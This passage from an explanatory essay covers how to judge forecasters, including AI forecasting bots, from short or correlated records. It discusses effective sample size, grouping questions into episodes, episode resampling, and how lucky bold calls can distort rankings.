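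Short records tend to make confident forecasters look better than they are when the events are unlikely. In the earlier example, the crowd says 1%, the forecaster says 5%, and 5% is right. Over 13 such questions, there is a 51% chance that none of the events happens and the crowd scores better on every question, so the forecaster is more likely than not to lose. The forecaster makes up the loss only when one of the events occurs. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay by a tournament participant, describes this problem and a related one. On one set of questions, the author beat the crowd on most of the unlikely events but did badly on a single question of intermediate probability, which explained most of the variation in scores. The essay also warns against judging people by their number of top-ten finishes, since overconfidence raises the chance of an occasional very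 good result even though it loses points in the long run.

Searching a large field for a winner makes false positives more likely. To keep the overall chance of one at 5% across 300 contestants, each test needs a threshold of about 0.017%. The formula then becomes roughly 19.6/s², which triples the sample. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench against the market prices they had been shown. Two entries beat the price on an ordinary test, about as many as chance would produce, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus still takes the two seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is fair, since a forecaster named in advance needs less evidence than one noticed only for topping the table.

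### How well skill persists

Simulations show how much luck can affect scores, but not how much real forecasters differ in skill. The best test of skill is whether people who did well on one set of questions also do well on another. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, ran the largest test of this kind, over several seasons of geopolitical questions.

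In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) took 515 people who forecast alone and split each person's questions at random into two halves, averaging about 21 questions each. Scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74. On the usual interpretation, about three-quarters of the variation in scores came from stable differences between people. That is far more than the coin-toss model would suggest for 21 questions, probably because anyone could take part and some participants were much worse than others.

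Rankings changed more from one season to the next. For people who stated probabilities, the correlation between ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.37 in one pair of seasons and 0.44 in another. For people who traded on prediction markets, ranked by their earnings, it was 0.25 and 0.18. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who finishes two standard deviations above average in one season can expect to finish only about 0.8 standard deviations above average in the next.

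Several things could explain the drop from 0.74. A random split puts questions from the same months in both halves, so a lucky view of one event could improve both scores. People's effort also varies from year to year, and it mattered in these tournaments, since forecasters who updated more often were more accurate. Scores were also more consistent across the two halves for people's last forecasts (0.83) than for their first (0.68). A good record in such a tournament partly reflects diligence in following the news, which has little chance to show in a survey that collects a forecast about AI once and never updates it.

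The superforecasters stayed accurate for two more years, which is the strongest evidence that skill lasts, since luck alone would have sent them back towards the average. The project had picked the top 2% after each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. Part of their success may have come from the project placing them in elite teams, where they could share information. Picking a top group is also easier than picking a single winner, since a few lucky entrants do little harm to a large group's accuracy.

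The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament funded by the US intelligence community, shows how quickly a track record becomes useful. In the first season, one research team had 326 volunteers forecasting 188 geopolitical questions. The second season had 547 paid participants and 398 questions. Everyone first took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, so researchers could compare how well psychological traits and past forecasts predicted later accuracy.

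The traits helped before any questions had resolved. Together with age, gender and education, they explained 14% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. In both seasons, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the traits did after only 20 resolved questions. But "past performance" included how active each person had been, so this is weaker evidence that past accuracy alone predicts well. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts made was a better predictor than estimated ability until about 40 questions had resolved. Volunteers also chose which questions to answer and tried only 14 on average, so a 20-question record contained just a few answers from many of them.

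The predictions kept improving as records grew longer. In the first season, one model combined the traits with past scores, adjusted for each question's difficulty and timing. After 80 questions, it explained 57% of the variation in later accuracy, compared with 34% when it used simple average scores. In the second season, the adjusted version explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation between scores on two halves of the questions was 0.36 among the volunteers and 0.54 among the paid participants. The paid participants answered about 55 questions each, which may be why their scores were more stable.

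These results are encouraging for weighting forecasters, but they all come from geopolitics. They show that a modest track record can separate better from worse forecasters in a mixed crowd. A panel of AI experts and superforecasters has a narrower range of skill, so the same number of questions will separate its members less clearly.

### What forecasting bots add

Bots can answer hundreds of questions in a few weeks, so their contests show how well large samples separate skill from luck. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecasts of superforecasters and the public with the forecasts of several AI models on 200 questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122. The superforecasters' lead of about 0.025 was significant (p < 0.001). On a larger set of 1,000 questions, the two best models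 scored 0.123 and 0.126, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.096) even with 6,389 scored forecasts. Those forecasts were also far from independent, since the benchmark scored many questions at several dates and built half of the questions by combining pairs of others.

ForecastBench now releases 500 questions every two weeks and keeps a new model off its main leaderboard for 50 days. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a reliable estimate of performance takes about that long. According to Dominus, the benchmark's own analysis found that the stability of its rankings on market questions levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. After 50 days, the rankings are good enough to put models in broad groups, though about 30% of the models in the top quarter will still drop out of it.

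More questions do not help if two forecasters never answer the same ones. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues note that the comparison between them depends entirely on other models that answered some of the same questions as each.

Metaculus's spring 2026 bot contest, which ran from January to April, had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from economics to AI. Eleven of the bots used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched for information in different ways, so the contest directly tested whether search tools matter. The best-scoring version averaged 3.47 points per question more than the field, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.04 to 8.99. A version using a news service called AskNews averaged 3.23, with an interval from −0.29 to 6.76.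 Nearly 300 questions were too few to tell which of the two was better, and only three of the set-ups had intervals that did not overlap with the AskNews version's.

The top ten bots were just as hard to separate. Their average scores ran from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. Narrowing those intervals to 2 points would take about 18 times as many questions, or about six years at the contest's pace. By then, nobody would still be running the same bots. Some entrants changed their bots even during the contest, so their records mix results from different systems.

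Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so their luck in qualifying could not affect the comparison. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, on a scale of 100 times the difference in log score. If the two teams were equally good, a lead at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,300 questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points over 93 questions. Scores varied more in that contest, but confirming a lead that large needed only about 27 questions.

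Metaculus points out that a lead too small to confirm is different from a tie. Likewise, the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that several bots are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters rules out a large gap between them, but not a small one in either direction.

A high average on few questions should also be read with caution. A bot from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, answered only 51 questions in the spring contest. Its average score would have put it in the top five, but it placed 41st because Metaculus ranks bots by total score, partly to limit the effect of lucky short records. Metaculus could not tell whether the bot was good or lucky. FutureSearch (2026) later reported that its bot stood first of 163 in the summer contest. That suggests the spring average was more than luck, though the company may have improved the bot in between.

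Comparing groups can reveal a difference that is hard to see in individual records. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a longer-reasoning version, and the longer-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. If longer reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. The evidence is weaker than this figure implies because the pairs answered the same questions, but it is still stronger than most of the single comparisons. Someone weighting AI forecasters could likewise test whether, for example, people who publish detailed reasoning do better as a group before trying to rank individuals.

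FutureSearch, a company with its own question set, gave nine agents the same 1,430 yes/no questions and found significant differences in 22 of the 36 pairs. One agent was clearly ahead, but the test could not separate the next four, whose Brier scores were within 0.004 of each other. On another set, where the gaps were larger, FutureSearch resampled the questions at random 10,000 times. The leading model, which scored 0.134 against the runner-up's 0.149, came first every time. Resampling the same questions cannot show whether the ranking would hold in another year, when other kinds of events might dominate.

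### Sample sizes by purpose

The number of resolved questions needed depends on how the weights will be used. Excluding bad forecasters takes the fewest. Sorting the rest into broad groups and weighting everyone in a group equally takes more, but misplacing a forecaster near a boundary does little harm. Ranking the best forecasters takes the most and helps least, because their forecasts are already nearly equally good. So few AI questions have resolved that even someone who answered every yes/no question in Metaculus's analysis would have a record long enough only to show whether they were a very bad forecaster.

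The table uses the formula for two forecasters whose errors are independent, and it counts independent questions. Picking forecasters from a large field requires more questions, as does using questions whose outcomes are correlated.

| Purpose | Errors compared | Independent questions needed | Evidence from real contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding bad forecasters | 0.30 to 0.40 against 0.10 | About 50 to 100 | Metaculus: 93 questions clearly separated teams 20 points apart |
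| Weighting groups | 0.20 to 0.25 against 0.10 | About 160 to 340 | Dominus: about 70% of ForecastBench's top quarter stay there after 50 days |
| Ranking the best | 0.05 to 0.08 against 0.10 | About 1,400 to 7,800 | FutureSearch: 1,430 questions could not separate four of nine agents |

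## Correcting for questions that resolve together

One new AI model can determine how dozens of forecasting questions resolve. If it is much better than earlier models, scores on several benchmarks rise within days. Its developer's revenue may then grow, rivals may hurry their own releases and legislators may respond. Forecasters do well or badly on all these questions together, depending on whether they expected a strong model, so their records contain less information than the number of questions suggests.

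A single release can also settle forecasts made for different years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench Pro beat the median LEAP expert's forecast for 2026 and matched the forecast for the end of 2030.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026 only one had been solved. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and some easier problems at once on September 1. Nearly 100 AI agents solved one of the easier problems, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, which concerns fluids with viscosity, and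 gave them the Euler solution. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, they proved that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in finite time. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Earlier in the year Alpöge had used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and an OpenAI model had solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. These results were not independent. OpenAI began its September effort after hearing rumors that two Millennium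 problems had been solved, and later linked the rumors to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

A year earlier, LEAP had asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and coauthor of LEAP's research, gave a different set of answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

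| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be 12 to 18 months away. Mayland called that statement the biggest influence on the forecast. Seventeen forecasters answered a stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median date was December 2035.

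The September proof makes the higher forecasts on all these questions look better, but the questions may not all resolve the same way. Mayland pointed out that the LEAP question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. A proof from September 2026 cannot meet those conditions before the end of 2027. Mayland's 2% will therefore almost certainly score better than the median expert's 10% on the 2027 question, although AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question is still open, since the institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far. The institute defended the "unhurried" pace of its evaluations in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4.

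The mathematics results affected other forecasts too. Todd's 32% for FrontierMath and 7% for a famous open problem, described earlier, both turned out too low for much the same reason. Counting them as two independent misses would overstate the evidence against Todd, just as counting several successes on these questions as independent would overstate an optimist's skill.

### Effective sample size

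Calculating a record's effective sample size starts with the difference between the scores of two forecasters, A and B, on each question. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of σ, two differences from the same episode have a correlation of r, and differences from separate episodes are independent.

An episode of m questions contributes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ². The variance of its total is therefore

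mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent questions it would be mσ². Correlation multiplies the noise variance by 1 + (m − 1)r but leaves the expected lead unchanged, so it has the same effect as shortening the record by that factor. For n questions in episodes of equal size,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 40 questions fall into 5 episodes of 8, with a correlation of r = 0.6 within each episode, the divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2. The 40 questions are then equivalent to 40 / 5.2 = 7.7, or about 8, independent questions. That is far fewer than the 69 that the sample-size formula requires to detect a forecaster who is 30 percentage points off on every question with a true probability of 50%.

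| Grouping of 40 questions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes of 2 | 36 | 31 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 episodes of 4 | 31 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 episodes of 8 | 24 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 episode of 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Adding questions to the same episodes soon stops helping. With r = 0.6, five episodes are worth at most 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3, independent questions, however many questions each contains. A sixth episode of 8 questions would raise the total from 7.7 to 9.2.

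Real episodes differ in size, and large ones reduce the effective sample size the most. The formula still works if m is the sum of the squared episode sizes divided by n. For one episode of 20 questions and four of 5 questions each, m is 500 / 40 = 12.5, and the effective sample size falls to 5.1.

### Why r concerns score differences

The outcomes of two questions can be perfectly correlated without making the comparison between two forecasters any noisier. Suppose A gives a probability of a, B gives b, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. The difference between their Brier scores is

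(a − o)² − (b − o)² = a² − b² − 2o(a − b)

Only the last term depends on the outcome, and its size depends on how far apart A's and B's forecasts are. If they give the same forecast, the outcome doesn't affect the difference between their scores. When the outcomes of two questions are positively correlated, the score differences are also positively correlated if A's forecast is higher than B's on both questions, and negatively correlated if it is higher on one and lower on the other.

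Suppose one model release decides eight questions, so that all of them resolve yes or all resolve no. Forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 30% on every question. If the questions resolve yes, A's total Brier score is 3.2 better than B's, and if they resolve no, it is 3.2 worse. The eight questions therefore amount to one large bet on the release. Now suppose A says 70% on four of the questions and 30% on the other four, while B does the reverse. Their totals are equal whatever happens, although the outcomes are just as correlated as before.

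So r depends on which two forecasters are compared as well as on the questions. It will usually be high when an AI optimist faces a pessimist, because the optimist is on the same side of almost every question. Two optimists who disagree about which benchmarks will rise fastest may have a much lower r, so the same questions can provide more evidence about which of them is better. Using the correlation between outcomes would understate that evidence.

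### Grouping questions into episodes

The analyst should group the questions before anyone looks at the scores, to avoid choosing a grouping that favors a preferred forecaster. The analyst labels each question with the development that did most to decide it, such as a model release, a court ruling or a new export rule. Questions with the same label form an episode. Questions about the same event with different deadlines always belong together, as do questions about different thresholds on the same benchmark. If two developments decided a question, putting it in the larger episode is the more cautious choice.

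Forecasters' explanations can reveal links that aren't clear from the questions' wording. Many LEAP panelists with high forecasts for the Millennium problems cited progress on FrontierMath, which suggests that the same beliefs shaped their forecasts for that benchmark. Past errors also help show which questions belong together. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analyzed, a single "AI progress" group would have combined questions about benchmarks and computing power, whose errors ran in opposite directions.

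Suppose the 40 questions in the earlier example fall into these five episodes of eight questions each. The numbers are invented, and a positive lead means A had the better Brier score.

| Episode | A's average lead over B |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores after a model release | 0.35 |
| Mathematics results | 0.25 |
| Company revenue | 0.15 |
| Chip supply | −0.10 |
| New regulation | −0.15 |

A's average lead over all 40 questions is 0.10. To estimate r, first calculate the variance of the five averages, which is 0.0475, and multiply it by the episode size to get S = 0.38. Then calculate the variance of the individual differences within each episode and average the results. Suppose this gives W = 0.029. The estimate is

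r = (S − W) / (S + (m − 1)W) = 0.351 / 0.583 ≈ 0.6

If the questions were independent, the episode averages would vary only by chance, S would be about equal to W, and r would be near zero.

Five episodes give only a rough estimate of r. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.28 to 0.93, which gives an effective sample size from about 14 down to 5, far below 40. When there are too few data to estimate r at all, it is safest to assume that r is 1 and count each episode as one observation.

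### Resampling whole episodes

An analyst can also get an error range for A's lead without estimating r. The analyst draws five episodes at random from the five in the record, allowing repeats, and includes all eight questions from an episode each time it is drawn. The analyst then calculates A's average lead in that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The error range spans the middle 95% of the results.

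For the invented record, that range is −0.07 to 0.27, and B beats A in about 12% of the draws. Treating the 40 questions as independent would give roughly 0.02 to 0.18, which would look like a clear win for A. The FutureSearch test described earlier resampled single questions, so it could not reveal this problem.

Resampling gives too narrow a range when there are only a few episodes. Using the t-distribution to allow for having only five averages gives a range of −0.17 to 0.37. With a single episode, every draw returns the same episode, so the range has zero width however uncertain the estimate is.

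### When the grouping is disputed

The mathematics results show how hard it can be to draw boundaries between episodes. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are different problems, and different companies announced results on them more than ten weeks apart. But both results followed a rapid improvement in AI mathematics, and Alpöge's work led to the Riemann announcement and helped prompt OpenAI's effort. A reasonable person could count them as one episode or two.

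It's best to calculate the result with both groupings and trust a forecaster's lead only if it holds under the coarser one. If the first two episodes in the invented record were really one episode of 16 questions, the effective sample size would fall from 7.7 to 5.6 at the same r. Here the choice changes little, because A's lead was already too uncertain to use. When the two groupings lead to different weights, the forecaster should get the weight from the coarser one until more episodes have resolved.

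This caution can go too far. Almost every question about AI is linked to the general pace of progress, so an analyst who follows every link will end up with one episode and no way to compare forecasters. As a second check, the analyst can group questions by the quarter in which their outcomes became clear. This catches shared causes that the analyst missed, such as a model that affected both revenue and regulation, but it also puts the early and late effects of the same release in different groups.

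### How grouping changed the results in prediction markets

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied about 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs. They asked whether longshots, defined as purchases below 10 cents, lose money on average. Polymarket groups related contracts into events. For example, its event for the winner of the 2024 presidential election had a separate contract for each candidate.

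| Unit given equal weight | Average return on longshots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% |
| Each event | +4.09% | 1.29% to 6.90% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to 8.30% |

The first two intervals lie on opposite sides of zero. Events with many contracts had lower longshot returns, and counting every contract separately gave those events more influence. Giving each event equal weight raised the average return by 10.3 percentage points, while changing the weights of contracts within an event moved it by less than 0.1 points.

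Even hundreds of millions of trades can leave wide error ranges when the money is concentrated in a few events. For sports, the return per dollar spent on longshots was 18%, with an interval from −75% to 111%. For technology markets, the category closest to AI, the loss weighted by contract was about 21%, with an interval that excluded zero. Weighted by dollars, the loss was similar but the interval included zero.

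The study measured returns at resolution rather than the skill of individual forecasters, but a forecaster's average score can change sign in the same way. Resampling whole episodes corrects the error range but doesn't change the average, so how much each episode counts towards the average is a separate decision. If A's true lead is the same in every episode, the most precise average weights an episode of m questions by m / (1 + (m − 1)r). At r = 0.6, an episode of 20 questions gets about 1.6 times the weight of a one-question episode, rather than 20 times. If the lead differs between large and small episodes, as longshot returns did on Polymarket, no single weighting is right, and the record should include both averages.

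Polymarket's headings also don't always match episodes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat their event-level result as secondary because some headings group alternative answers to one question and others group looser collections. A contract on the best-scoring AI model and a contract on a company's next release might have different headings even if the same launch decided both.

A single election can make thousands of traders look skilled. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analyzed trading on Kalshi, a US exchange, in the month before the 2024 presidential election. They compared the number of positions that won with the number implied by purchase prices, then divided the gap by its standard deviation, calculated as if all the positions were independent.

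Among traders with more than 100 trades, 6,136 placed over 90% of the money they put into the main presidential contracts on one side. The prices they paid implied that 51.0% of their positions would win, and 59.6% did. Their score was +25.8, which would be practically impossible by chance if the positions were independent. But every position depended on the same election. Had Kamala Harris won, 40.4% of the positions would have won, and the score would have been about −32. Crane and Strumpf conclude that one election is not enough to distinguish this group's result from luck.

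The same caution applies to their comparison of markets with poll-based forecasts. Kalshi's prices had better average Brier scores than both FiveThirtyEight and The Economist in all seven battleground states. If Kalshi and a rival were equally good and the states were independent, Kalshi would beat that rival in all seven about once in 128 tries. But Donald Trump won all seven, so anyone who was generally more confident in him would have scored better in each, which makes the results closer to one success than to seven.

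### Forecasters who make the same mistake

Crane and Strumpf also warn that prices on different markets are not independent forecasts. Traders can see prices on other exchanges, and Kalshi and Polymarket followed each other closely. So five markets that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

Correlated questions make it hard to tell which forecaster is better, but more episodes can solve that. Correlated forecasters are a separate problem because they make similar errors, so choosing between them does little to improve the combined forecast, even when everyone's skill is known exactly.

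To see why, we can write each forecast as the true probability plus a shared error c plus the forecaster's own error. If the weights add up to 1, the aggregate's error is c plus the weighted average of the individual errors. Good weights can reduce that average, but they leave c unchanged. If a shared mistaken assumption lowers every forecast by 20 points, it lowers the aggregate by 20 points too.

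LEAP's experts and superforecasters often give such similar forecasts that shifting weight from one group to the other would barely change the result. For the 2030 Millennium question, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Weighting individuals could still change the Millennium forecast, because a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more, but only by favoring people whose views differ from the median.

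An analyst can try to correct an error that forecasters share by moving the whole aggregate up or down, but estimating the size of the correction also requires independent episodes. The forecasters who underestimated three language-model benchmarks in the 2022 tournament mostly missed the same development, so their errors are weak evidence about how far to adjust a forecast of revenue or regulation.

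Shared errors can also make a bad habit look like skill. Suppose each event in a set has a true probability of 50%, and most forecasters say 30% because they trust the same outdated evidence. Someone who uses that evidence but always adds 20 points will say 50% and earn the best expected score. If the others later correct their mistake and say 50%, a forecaster with the same habit will say 70%.

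## Checking whether one lucky call made the record

A forecaster who habitually guesses high can also earn a good record from a single event. If most forecasters thought the event very unlikely, it is a shock, and a bold forecaster's gain from it is a windfall. In a short record, one windfall can outweigh the scores on all the other questions.

### Three forecasters and one shock

Suppose three people answer the same 20 questions, each decided by a separate episode. Each person's score is how much their Brier score beats the crowd's, so higher is better. On each of 19 questions, a steady forecaster beats the crowd by 0.01 and a bold forecaster loses to it by 0.01. A copier submits the crowd's forecast and always scores zero.

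On the last question, the crowd gives an event a 10% chance. The steady forecaster says 15%, the bold forecaster says 70%, and the event happens. The bold forecaster beats the crowd by 0.72, as in the earlier milestone example, and the steady forecaster beats it by about 0.09.

| | 19 ordinary questions | Shock | Total | Rank | Rank without the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold forecaster | −0.19 | +0.72 | 0.53 | 1st | 3rd |
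| Steady forecaster | +0.19 | +0.09 | 0.28 | 2nd | 1st |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3rd | 2nd |

Weights proportional to these totals would give the bold forecaster almost twice as much influence as the steady one, who did better on 19 of the 20 questions. The shock put the bold forecaster 0.63 ahead, and the steady one gains only 0.02 on each ordinary question, so it would take 32 ordinary questions to make up the difference.

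The bold forecaster may have had good reasons for saying 70%, but one event can't show whether they did. If the event's true probability was p, the bold forecaster's expected total is 1.2p − 0.67 and the steady forecaster's is 0.1p + 0.18. The bold forecaster's expected total is higher, and first place deserved, only if p is above 77%, which is more than the bold forecaster's own 70%. If the crowd's 10% was right, the bold forecaster would have finished last nine times out of ten, with a total of −0.67.

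### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study judgment and management, go further in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), arguing that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that irrational forecasters, who tend to overreact to signals, are more likely to make such calls.

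A small model shows how this works. In each period the outcome comes from a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2 only about 2.3% of the time. Forecasters see a signal equal to the outcome plus standard normal noise. Because the outcome and the noise have the same variance, the best estimate of the outcome is half the signal.

A careful forecaster reports that estimate and has a mean squared error of 0.5. An overreacting forecaster reports the whole signal, so their error equals the noise and their mean squared error is 1.

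Suppose the outcome is 2.5. The signal is then normally distributed around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The overreactor forecasts above 2 whenever the signal is above 2, which has probability 0.69. The careful forecaster does so only if the signal is above 4, which has probability 0.07. If the two types are equally common, someone who forecast above 2 before this outcome has a 91% chance of being an overreactor.

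The conclusion depends on the other forecasters in the field. For a well-informed forecaster whose noise has half the standard deviation, the best estimate is 80% of the signal, and this forecaster reports it.

| | Careful | Overreacting | Well-informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a forecast above 2 when the outcome is 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Forecasts above 2 in 10,000 periods | 23 | 787 | 127 |
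| Share of those forecasts followed by an outcome above 2 | 61% | 18% | 72% |

If all three types are equally common, the person who called the 2.5 has a 55% chance of being an overreactor and a 40% chance of being well-informed. One correct call makes it unlikely that they are an ordinary careful forecaster, but leaves open whether they know more than others or just exaggerate more. Their other extreme forecasts can help distinguish the two, because about four in five of an overreactor's extreme forecasts turn out wrong, compared with about one in four of a well-informed forecaster's.

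The same mechanism let mid-table contestants win Aldous's simulated tournaments.

### Evidence from economists

Denrell and Fang tested their argument in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. In the laboratory, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the wild predictions came from people with a high tolerance for risk and for going against the majority. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that observers remember the hits of people who make wild bets, although those people are the worst predictors on average.

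The Wall Street Journal data covered July 2002 to July 2005, when the survey had roughly 50 participants. Denrell and Fang called a forecast extreme if it was 20% above or below the average forecast, according to a Boston Globe article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

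Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast came closest to the outcome in the last period. Sohn had predicted high inflation when the consensus was low, partly because a California jeans maker could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

These results fit the model, but they are limited evidence about AI. Three years of surveys contain few independent episodes, and a forecast 20% away from the average is a modest surprise compared with a financial crisis or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all" is too strong, because a well-informed forecaster also makes bold predictions and is usually right about them.

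Denrell makes an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly predicted all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, because Silver's forecasts were close to other people's. But 50 correct calls in a single election are weak evidence of skill, as with Kalshi's seven battleground states.

### Judging all the bold calls

Someone planning for AI might reasonably object that shocks matter most, so a forecaster who is slightly worse on ordinary questions but foresees big changes could be more useful than a steady one. FT Alphaville adds that a forecaster's reasoning can be valuable whatever the outcome, as in Nouriel Roubini's 2006 speech about a coming housing collapse, which explained how the damage could spread through the financial system.

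These are good reasons to give shocks extra weight, but scoring only the shocks that happened would favor worse forecasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a "perfect" forecaster, who knows everything predictable about an outcome, and an "extremist", who has the same knowledge but always adds 2.5. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist scored better. The problem was greatest when outcomes were hard to predict, and disappeared when the forecasters had good enough information.

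Giving extra weight to events that happen also encourages exaggeration. Suppose a scorer counts the Brier score ten times if an event happens and once if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event has a 10% chance gets the best expected score by saying

(10 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

To avoid this, the scorer can decide which questions are most important before their outcomes are known, and give them the same extra weight whether or not the event happens. For forecasts of quantities, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that focus on the range of interest but still count every period. Under one such rule, focused on high outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

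The other way is to select questions by the forecast instead of the outcome. The analyst lists every question on which the forecaster differed from the crowd by, say, 30 percentage points or more, and scores them all.

In the 20-question example, the shock may be the only such question, and one is too few to judge. Suppose the bold forecaster had made ten such calls, each giving 70% to an event that the crowd put at 10%. Each hit gains 0.72 points against the crowd and each miss loses 0.48, so the forecaster needs four hits to break even. If the crowd was right and the events were independent, the chance of four or more hits would be 1.3%, so four hits would be good evidence that the forecaster knew something the crowd didn't. The crowd's forecasts imply one hit on average, which would leave the forecaster 3.6 points behind.

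A forecaster who exaggerates may still be useful. The overreactor in the model gets signals as good as the careful forecaster's, so halving the overreactor's forecasts makes them just as accurate. This works only if the exaggeration is consistent, and it also takes many bold calls to establish that.

### Testing for luck on Polymarket

Polymarket publishes every trade, so researchers can apply these ideas to more than a million accounts. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, found that 69% of 1.54 million trading accounts had lost money, while the top 1% had made 89% of all profits. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits.

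A large profit may come from one lucky bet, so Roberto Gómez-Cram and three coauthors designed a test that takes this into account. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the test. It keeps each account's choice of events, bet sizes, prices and timing, but randomly reverses whether the account bought or sold. It reverses all of an account's trades on the same event together, because they succeed or fail together. The test repeats this 10,000 times and counts the account as skilled if its real profit beats at least 95% of the random versions.

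Suppose one trader made $1,000 on one event and lost $10 on each of 19 others, for a total profit of $810. Half of the random versions keep the big win, and all of those make at least $810, so the test doesn't classify this trader as skilled. Another trader made $50 on each of 15 events and lost $50 on each of five others, for a total profit of only $500. Just 2% of the random versions do as well, so the test classifies this trader as skilled.

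An analyst can apply the same test to forecasting scores by randomly swapping the forecaster's and the crowd's forecasts on each episode. In the 20-question example, half of the random versions match or beat the bold forecaster's total. Only about one in a million matches the steady forecaster's total, though no real record would be that consistent.

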